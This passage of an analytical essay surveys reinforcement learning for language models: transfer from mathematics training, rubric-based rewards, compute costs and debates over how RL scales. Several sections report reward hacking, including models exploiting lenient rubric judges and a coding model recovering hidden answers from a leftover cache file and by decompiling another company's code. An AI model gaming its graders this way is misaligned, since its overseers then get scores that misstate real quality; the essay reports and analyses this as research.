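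The optimists have the better case for office tasks that take a few hours and leave a result someone can inspect. Suppliers already sell such tasks, and the main difficulty is making them well. The optimists' case is much weaker for work whose value becomes clear only after months or years. A supplier could build a thousand simulated companies and reward a model for running them profitably, but the model would be learning to run the simulations, and finding out whether it could run a real company would still take years.

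## Whether the gains reach work that is hard to check

A model could improve in two ways at work that no program can check. Skills learned on checkable problems might transfer to it, or developers might train the model on the work itself, using an imperfect verifier such as a judging model to set the rewards. Both work to some extent in experiments, but most of these use small models, and the results vary a great deal with the experimental setup.

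### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

In the best-known study of transfer, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. They found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained with RL transferred better than those trained by imitation, whatever their size or family.

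Released models differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled comparison by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate long, correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another using GRPO with rewards for right answers.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
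| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The RL model improved on all seven tests, while the imitating model got worse on four. Huan and colleagues think this is because RL trains a model on its own attempts and so changes it less. On mathematics problems, RL mostly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task.

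Most of the 55-point gain in planning, though, probably reflects how Huan and colleagues tested the base model. They measured its ACPBench score before RL at 10.7%. Cheng and colleagues, who later trained the same base model on mathematics problems from the same collection, measured it at 54.3%. Both teams' RL models ended up at about 65%.

This affects their main measure of transfer, which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. They report about 80% for transfer to other reasoning tasks, but the figure would be about 14% if the starting score in planning were 54.3%. The comparison with imitation still holds, but the transfer looks much smaller.

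### Mathematics and conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most careful tests of transfer to open-ended work. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, varying the choice of prompts and the type of reward separately. Some copies got their rewards from a verifier, and others from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never given a correct answer.

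| Training prompts and reward | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

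Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, reports how often a judging model prefers the trained model's replies. To see how much transferred, one can compare the gain from training on something else with the gain from training on the task itself:

transfer share = (score after other training − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

Training on mathematics problems with an answer key produced 45% of the gain that conversation training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Training on more questions with checkable answers didn't help much. An existing model trained on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

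In the other direction, conversation training improved MATH scores by 93% as much as mathematics training did, and scores on the harder AIME exams by 61% as much. These gains are surprising because nobody checked the model's answers. The reward model may recognise good reasoning, or both kinds of training may mainly bring out abilities the base model already had. The second possibility would also explain why 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tests, while conversation kept improving with more prompts.

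These figures probably overstate how much mathematics training would help a finished chatbot. The base model had never learned to hold a conversation, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to give a usable reply, which a finished chatbot can already do.

Two other studies found that training on one checkable task can improve performance on another. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning, then tested each on the other three subjects. The specialists beat the base model in nine of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics helped every other subject, but training on database queries made mathematics worse. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to theorems also improved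 from 83% to 88% on grade-school problems. Imitation alone left it at 82%, which agrees with Huan and colleagues. This transfer was all within mathematics, however.

### Why the base model and the training mix matter

Cheng and colleagues argue that RL mainly strengthens strategies a base model already uses. If they are right, the same training can affect two models differently, as it did their Qwen and Gemma models. For example, a model that solves mathematics problems by listing cases might get better at finding bugs, while one that looks for a formula might check fewer cases than before.

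Training can also weaken skills it doesn't reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, describes experiments in which training on mathematics alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13% but reduced coding performance by 3%. Training on both mathematics and puzzles reduced coding performance by 23%, and adding code to the training prevented this drop. A likely reason is that mathematics and puzzles both reward a short final answer, so nothing in the training stopped the model from getting worse at writing whole programs.

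The variety of training tasks may also affect which part of a skill transfers. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tested two models on mathematics, one trained on a single kind of artificial task and the other on several kinds. The model trained on one kind was better at long mechanical calculations and scored higher on MATH, while the model trained on several was better at choosing an approach and scored higher on five harder benchmarks.

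If this pattern holds more widely, a model might learn from mathematics to break a legal problem into parts, but would still need legal training to handle each part well. The pattern also fits the advice of a researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain that training tasks should build on shared skills.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers who want to train directly on open-ended work can't have human experts mark every attempt. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of pieces of professional work. At an hour each, marking the 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's training would take one person about 2,650 working years. Developers therefore use a model as the judge, often guided by a rubric.

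Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this to medicine and science. For each training question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. The model in training then wrote 16 responses, and GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria each response met. The reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

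GRPO then uses these rewards the same way it would use right-or-wrong ones. RLVR is the special case where the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting the problem too fast is risky. Suppose a response does the calculation correctly and recommends the full 780:

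| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes how severe the condition is | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

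The response gets a reward of 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38, even though its advice could harm the patient. This does no damage if some of the other 15 responses recommend a safe dose and get higher rewards. But if all 16 recommend a dose of 780, training will favour whichever response presents the dangerous advice most thoroughly.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they tested models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by doctors. Models trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each response with a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the reference answer. Models trained with rubrics written without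 a reference answer scored 32.0%.

HealthBench also scores responses against a list of criteria, so it can't show whether they improved in ways that no rubric covers. GPT-4o-mini, which set the training rewards, was also the judge in the main tests. Rubric training did raise scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% over training without a rubric.

Developers can also use both kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

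### Partial credit for using tools

A rubric can also give partial credit when a model rarely finishes a task. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that required it to use calendars, databases, email and other software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each attempt, and the reward was the share of essential steps completed.

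On Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark, the model met at least half of the criteria on 31.9% of tasks, up from 15.8%, and at least three quarters on 17.3%, up from 7.7%. It also learned to stop when it had finished, whereas before it had often continued until it reached the step limit.

This is good evidence that imperfect rewards can train a useful skill, but not that the skill transfers, since the training tasks closely resembled the test. The model still failed to meet half of the criteria on about two thirds of tasks. In a sample attempt that Scale published, a model needed customer feedback rates, looked for them in a financial database and retrieved a company's share price instead. Scale also promotes the dataset it used, so it has a reason to report good results.

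### Models that judge their own proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they were too hard to grade automatically. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade them in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. The model then learned to predict those scores, with a reward of 1 minus the size of its error.

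This left a loophole, because the verifier could correctly score a bad proof as 0 while citing faults that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real. With the meta-verifier's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed just as accurate.

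DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. If the response has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Proof | The model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
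| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The second term penalizes a model for presenting a bad proof as correct, so the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. DeepSeek therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

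The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Mathematicians checked these results, and their judgment is much stronger evidence than a judging model's approval. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before it revised any of them.

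The method depends on experts agreeing about whether a proof is right, and on a careful reader being able to find an error without knowing the solution. Such a reader could find some errors in a court filing, such as a misquoted statute, but a business strategy may have none that anyone can find by reading it.

### What happens when training exploits the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

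score = true quality + bias + noise

As with faulty coding tests, a judge's consistent errors do the most harm. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers, training makes long answers more common whether or not they are better.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models.

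With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often gave credit when a response met only one part of a criterion, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. The medical model's performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. "Rubrics as Rewards" also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, so its results may include some false credit too.

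With the stronger judge, the share of bad credits stayed between 15% and 28%, and the medical model kept improving on HealthBench. But the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel compared medical responses using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

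The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should contain.

No humans judged overall quality in the study. Its panel agreed with experts on individual criteria about as often as experts agree with each other, but nobody checked the panel's preferences between whole answers. Each setting also had only one training run.

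*RubricArmor* (2026) describes several remedies. One drops random criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice, and another finds and repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell from the model's probabilities when its real quality has stopped rising, so a developer can stop training then. Stopping early limits the damage, but it also means that more compute no longer improves the model.

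### Professional work, writing and research

GDPval tests whether models can do professional work well enough to satisfy people in the same profession. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. On a sample of 220 tasks, experts compared models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

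That result is a year old, so it is only a baseline for today's models, but the experts' reasons are still informative. GPT-5 was best at following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1 won overall and was particularly strong in layout and formatting. Telling GPT-5 to check its files more carefully raised its win rate by about five percentage points. A verifier that looks only at the final answer would not reward layout or careful presentation.

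Both o3 and GPT-5 did better on GDPval when they used more reasoning, so the benefits extend beyond mathematics and code. However, the tasks came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave the models less context. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on unwritten knowledge.

Reasoning models' early lead seems to have been smaller in this kind of work than in mathematics. Despite o1's large lead on AIME, OpenAI's raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some ordinary language tasks. OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time on GDPval, which may also suggest a smaller lead. But GDPval's win rate against professionals is on a different scale from an exam score, and a jump could easily go unnoticed with only a handful of models.

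For writing, models score the answers in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and these judges may share the biases of the reward models used in training. Open-ended research is even harder to score, since someone has to decide whether a question was worth asking and then wait to see whether the findings hold up. Muse Spark's score on FrontierScience Research doesn't show how much of its research ability came from RL.

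### Transfer, better judges or more tasks

Some developers think they can train models on hard-to-check work with general methods. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek call self-checking in mathematics a feasible research direction but say that much work remains. Amodei makes the broader claim that RL will start to generalise widely once it covers enough kinds of task, as pretraining did.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI, who expects only limited generalisation, told Kantrowitz that companies' models had become more different from one another over the previous year, as some companies concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer tasks. This is a further reason for doubt, because the choice of tasks would matter less if training transferred freely. But the models could also differ because of their data, tools or product design. Scale also has a commercial interest in Rane's view, because the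 training tasks it sells would be worth less if training on a few subjects were enough.

People who expect developers to train models directly on most valuable tasks don't need to assume that skills transfer much between occupations. Barber and Denain describe partnerships that could help developers build that training, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. The partner companies know their own products well enough to help write realistic tasks.

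Will Brown's *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains how developers can make some messy work checkable by starting from the answer. A developer can take a document, have a model write a question the document answers, then train another model to find the answer without being told where to look. The same approach works with finished code or a fact planted in simulated office software. Brown's company, Prime Intellect, sells tools for this kind of training. He warns that tasks outside the training distribution remain a problem.

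Even broad coverage needs some transfer, because a developer that buys 5,000 accounting tasks still needs the model to handle accounting work those tasks leave out. Coverage also needs good verifiers, so it is least likely to succeed in work that rubrics describe badly.

A large experiment could distinguish between these views. A developer could train one model on tasks from 40 of GDPval's occupations and another, with the same total compute, on tasks from all 44, then compare them on new work from the four occupations left out of the first model's training. If RL generalises as Amodei expects, the transfer share should approach 100% as the number of training occupations grows. If Rane is right, it should level off well below that. If it levels off but the model trained on all 44 does well on new kinds of task within each occupation, training on every occupation would be the better strategy.

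The graders would have to be human experts who had never seen the training rubrics. Otherwise, the experiment might measure only how well each model had learned to score with a judge. They should also grade output from several points during training, to see whether quality peaks while the reward is still rising. GDPval used nine comparisons per task for each model. At about an hour per comparison, grading its 220 tasks takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. At $100 an hour, that would cost $200,000 per model, less than suppliers charge for a high-quality copy of Slack.

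## How much room is left to scale

Even if each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, each one adds more to the training budget than the last. A tenfold increase barely changes the total when RL is a tiny share of the budget, but makes it 5.5 times as large when RL is already half.

### The price of each tenfold step

Let r be the cost of RL divided by the cost of pretraining. If a developer multiplies RL by m and leaves pretraining alone, the total cost of training grows by a factor of

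(1 + m · r) / (1 + r)

For a base model that cost $100 million to pretrain, four tenfold steps look like this:

| RL spending | Total training cost | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million → $10 million | $101 million → $110 million | 1.09 |
| $10 million → $100 million | $110 million → $200 million | 1.8 |
| $100 million → $1 billion | $200 million → $1.1 billion | 5.5 |
| $1 billion → $10 billion | $1.1 billion → $10.1 billion | 9.2 |

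The first two steps together roughly double the total, while the next two multiply it by about 50 for the same gain in score. How much growth is left that would add relatively little to the total therefore depends on where the leading companies are in this table.

### RL's share of training compute

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed little about this. At the launch of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a chart on which o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1, but the presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI infers that it shows only RL compute, because the earliest point on the chart scores about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little total training compute would get almost nothing right.

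In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small, especially next to pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that showed the bars for RL and pretraining at about the same height. Ord takes this as a sign that xAI had reached parity. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close.

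The AI coding company Cursor trained its Composer 1.5 model with 20 times as much RL as Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. Cursor didn't name the base model, and RL can overtake pretraining more easily if the base model took little compute to pretrain.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its largest model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It did not publish the cost of pretraining, but that can be estimated from the compute used. The model has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's V3. If Xiaomi paid the same per operation as DeepSeek, pretraining cost around $13 million and RL about a fifth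 of that.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.8% of chip time | Disclosed figures |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About equal | Inferred from xAI's chart |
| Alibaba's Qwen models (January 2026) | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 100% | Stated by Cursor, for all post-training |
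| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | About 20% | Inferred from the cost of RL |

RL's share of compute is harder to estimate for DeepSeek's later models. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek-V3.2 as taking thousands of RL steps, but the compute used also depends on the size of each step. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took less than 4% as much chip time as V3's training.

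Companies evidently differ a lot in how much of their training compute they use for RL. Todd's description of RL as a majority of all training compute may be right for some, but it can't have been right for Google in early 2026 if Kourabi and Patel's estimates are anywhere near correct. They thought Google had raised RL's share for Gemini 3 but still used little compute for it compared with its rivals.

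These shares also leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the financial accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. If most research compute goes to experiments, a company may be able to enlarge its final RL run for a while by running fewer of them.

### Epoch's convergence forecast

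In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing faster than total training compute. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. If that pace continued, and if RL already used more than a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs, it would catch up with them within about a year. After that, a developer could expand RL only as fast as its total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

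Under a logarithmic law, slowing from tenfold growth in RL compute every four months to fourfold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from extra RL compute to a fifth of what it had been. The faster rate gives three tenfold increases a year, and the slower rate gives the equivalent of 0.6.

Epoch based its starting point partly on its estimate that R1's RL had cost about $1 million, but DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000. Starting three or four times lower delays the point when RL compute catches up with the largest runs by less than three months, because at the assumed growth rates it was gaining on them about 250-fold a year.

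The forecast's timing was more accurate for some companies than for others. xAI may have reached parity two months after the forecast, and Cursor had passed it by February 2026, at least for its own base model. Google seems to have been well short of parity at that point. A company that moved slowly on RL in 2025 could still scale it at low cost in 2026.

Even fourfold growth may not last. In an online discussion of Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, one commenter estimated that training compute had grown about 12-fold every two years since 2022 while costs rose sixfold. He thought companies could in principle finance two or three more years at that pace, but he expected growth to slow sooner.

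### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Epoch's forecast is about how fast RL compute can grow. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) makes the more pessimistic claim that RL compute also improves models little once a company has to pay full price for it.

He starts from OpenAI's two o1 charts. When o1 had 100 times as much compute for answering, its AIME score rose from about 20% to about 80%. When it had 100 times as much RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same improvement. To get from 20% to 80%, a developer would need 10,000 times as much RL, compared with 100 times as much inference-time compute. (His own readings of the RL chart, taken at face value, give a figure closer to 4,000.)

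The o3 launch chart fits this well. The score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o3, which had ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL went into that model. Ord supposes that it was another tenfold increase because that would fit the pattern.

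Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are limited. Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points, from one company and mostly one exam, and outsiders can't see the details that such trends depend on. Epoch also noted that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the improved recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as ordinary GRPO on comparable tests, although those runs were far smaller than OpenAI's.

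This reply is strong because the gap Ord found between RL and longer thinking is only a factor of two in slope. If OpenAI has doubled the slope of its RL curve since o3, scaling up RL 100-fold would now help about as much as scaling up thinking 100-fold. Epoch thinks considerable progress of this kind is likely. OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget, and companies have since built better and more varied training tasks. But nobody outside the companies has measured the newer slope, so Epoch's reply gives reason to doubt Ord's figure but doesn't provide a new one.

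Ord's 10,000-to-100 ratio compares two ways of improving a model that has already learned to reason at length. A commenter asked him whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by letting the pre-RL version think for 100 times as long. It almost certainly couldn't, since 64 votes did so little for GPT-4o. Ord repeated that RL improves performance mainly by enabling longer chains of thought. Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often the better use of compute for tasks the model can solve at all, but notes that RL also lets models solve tasks that no amount of thinking could solve before.

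### A million-fold increase for one GPT-sized step

Each move from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord estimates how much RL would give a similar improvement:

1. A 100-fold increase in training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference-time compute, according to Jones's experiments with Hex and a separate analysis by Epoch AI.
2. RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference-time compute.
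3. A 1,000-fold increase is three tenfold steps, so RL needs six, which is a million-fold increase.

Ord thinks RL had already grown about a million-fold by October 2025, while total training cost at most doubled. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another million-fold increase would multiply the total by roughly a million too. He illustrates this with Grok 4, for which xAI used 200,000 chips. The company would have to replace every chip with five data centres as large as the original and use five years of the world's electricity.

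The conclusion that such a run is impossible is safe, but the figure of a million is unreliable because each step of the calculation multiplies the error of the one before. Jones found that ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search, so 100 times as much training replaces about 225 times as much, not 1,000. Doubling the number of tenfold steps then gives about 50,000-fold. Changing this one input, which came from a board game, makes the result 20 times lower than Ord's figure, though the run would still be far too expensive from parity.

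A commenter Ord calls Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold steps as pretraining, whereas Ord's figures imply three times as many. If Jacob's guess is right, 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL would match a GPT-sized step. Starting from parity, the lower figure would multiply total training compute by about 500, which would take several years at fourfold growth a year. A step that is impossible on Ord's figures would then take until the early 2030s, if compute keeps growing at that rate.

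Another commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* questioned whether a single exchange rate between pretraining and RL makes sense. For skills that either could teach, a developer might do best to use only 5% of its compute for RL. But RL can also directly teach skills that hardly appear in any text, such as operating a particular program over a long task, and a company might reasonably use 70% of its compute for RL to develop them. The commenter expects useful text for pretraining to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, after which RL might still be the best option available even if its returns are poor.

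### Information per unit of compute

Ord connected the shallow slope to an argument he had made a month earlier about how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, because it finds out which token came next. He puts this at up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits later, once the model can predict most of the text. In RL with right-or-wrong rewards, the model writes a whole rollout and receives at most one bit. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining.

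The gap widens as tasks get longer. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that rollouts in Xiaomi's run averaged about 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, which puts the ratio at around 400,000.

The number of bits a model learns is a poor measure of their value, and the same problem affects Karpathy's complaint about learning "through a straw". Most of what a model learns from a web page is unrelated to the tasks its users care about, while a reward always relates to those tasks.

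Jacob raised a more specific objection. If RL were 10,000 times less informative than pretraining throughout, the whole curve would move four tenfold steps to the right on a chart with a logarithmic axis, but it would be just as steep. The information argument can explain why RL needs a lot of compute to begin with, but it can explain poor scaling only if each unit of compute becomes less informative as training goes on.

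Ord accepted this and suggested how it might happen. R1-Zero's responses grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it will rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

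That would account for a slope half as steep as pretraining's, though Ord had estimated one only a third as steep, and he offered the explanation tentatively. Jacob noted that it also suggests a remedy, controlling the length of the rollouts. Xiaomi partly limited length by reducing the reward for successful rollouts that were much longer than others on the same problem. Its models' token use still generally rose along with their scores.

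Developers can also extract more than one bit from a rollout. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and still finishes the task after hundreds of other calls, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a way to correct it directly. The training software inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint, which provides a separate training signal for every token in that turn.

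Xiaomi used a judging agent instead. On some coding tasks, it multiplied the right-or-wrong test result by scores for the quality of the solution and for how the model had worked, so the model could still learn from a group in which every attempt passed. All grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of the larger model's run. With these methods, Ord's figure of one bit per rollout is no longer a ceiling, although a judge can just as easily supply wrong information.

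### Progress since the forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best place to check whether the end of cheap RL growth has slowed AI progress overall. Epoch AI's September 2026 data show no slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

This counts against anyone who expected a visible slowdown by now, but Ord did not quite expect one. In October 2025 he thought a further tenfold increase in RL could produce one more jump beyond GPT-5. In the version he published in November, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. In a later discussion he predicted slight slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He reasoned that RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold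 again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run of that size.

A clean test would need the RL compute behind GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the models in between, which OpenAI has not published. Without it, steady progress has several possible explanations. RL may still have used little compute, its methods may have improved, as Epoch AI supposed, or pretraining may have produced some of the gains. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would mean that 18 months of gains came from post-training. They also report that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining by January 2026. Epoch had predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

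A larger base model would also make RL more productive. Shen and colleagues found this in chess, and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports the same for a commercial coding agent, where a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. The two kinds of training are therefore hard to separate even in principle, and a company that has reached parity can still get more from RL by scaling up both.

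The years from 2027 on will be more informative. If RL is at or near parity everywhere by then and the index still rises by 14 points or more a year, Ord's claim that compute has become a much weaker driver of progress will be hard to defend, unless a new method is producing the gains. Ord says his main claim is about compute, and that automated research or another breakthrough could make up the difference.

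### Finding enough hard tasks

The faster a model improves, the sooner it runs out of training problems hard enough to learn from. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5, the model began to get most of its tasks right, so the company had to select and create harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

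Well-checked problems can be expensive to produce. *RLVE* (2025) reports that DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to construct, compared with 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero's entire RL run. *RLVE* offers a cheaper source of problems, environments that adapt to the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more from these than from DeepMath in the same number of steps. This result is encouraging for mathematics and puzzles, but it is weaker evidence about office work, where someone has to know what a good result looks like.

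The problem with synthetic tasks is that they leave traces of the answer. Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs, from a leftover cache file, and reconstructed another company's software interface by decompiling its code. Before training, Xiaomi had an agent search for such leaks. The agent kept finding more weaknesses after each round of repairs, and the team continued until it could find none. Confirmed cheating still occurred during training, though in under 2% of rollouts. A developer that wants ten times as many tasks must do ten times as much of this work or find a reliable way to automate it.

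### Waiting for long rollouts

R1-Zero's training took about 69 seconds per step. A rollout of 150,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 25 minutes, not counting the time tools take to run. If each step took that long, 10,400 steps one after another would take six months. More chips don't help much, because they let a developer run more rollouts in parallel but don't make any single rollout finish sooner.

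Developers can avoid waiting for every rollout to finish. Xiaomi collected each batch once it had enough finished rollouts, interrupted the rest, and resumed them after updating the model. Kourabi and Patel cite an experiment in which updating the model in the middle of its rollouts allowed twice as many training iterations in the same time. Both methods are limited by staleness, because parts of the rollouts come from an older version of the model. Developers can also take fewer, larger steps. Xiaomi used about 25,000 rollouts per step, compared with R1-Zero's 512.

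Large runs also break down. Xiaomi lost time to faulty chip memory, a network failure that cut off the grader, and one chip that received 30 times its share of the work. Engineers can solve these problems, but the limits of physical experiments are harder to overcome. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes several hours, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

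### The pauses of 2026

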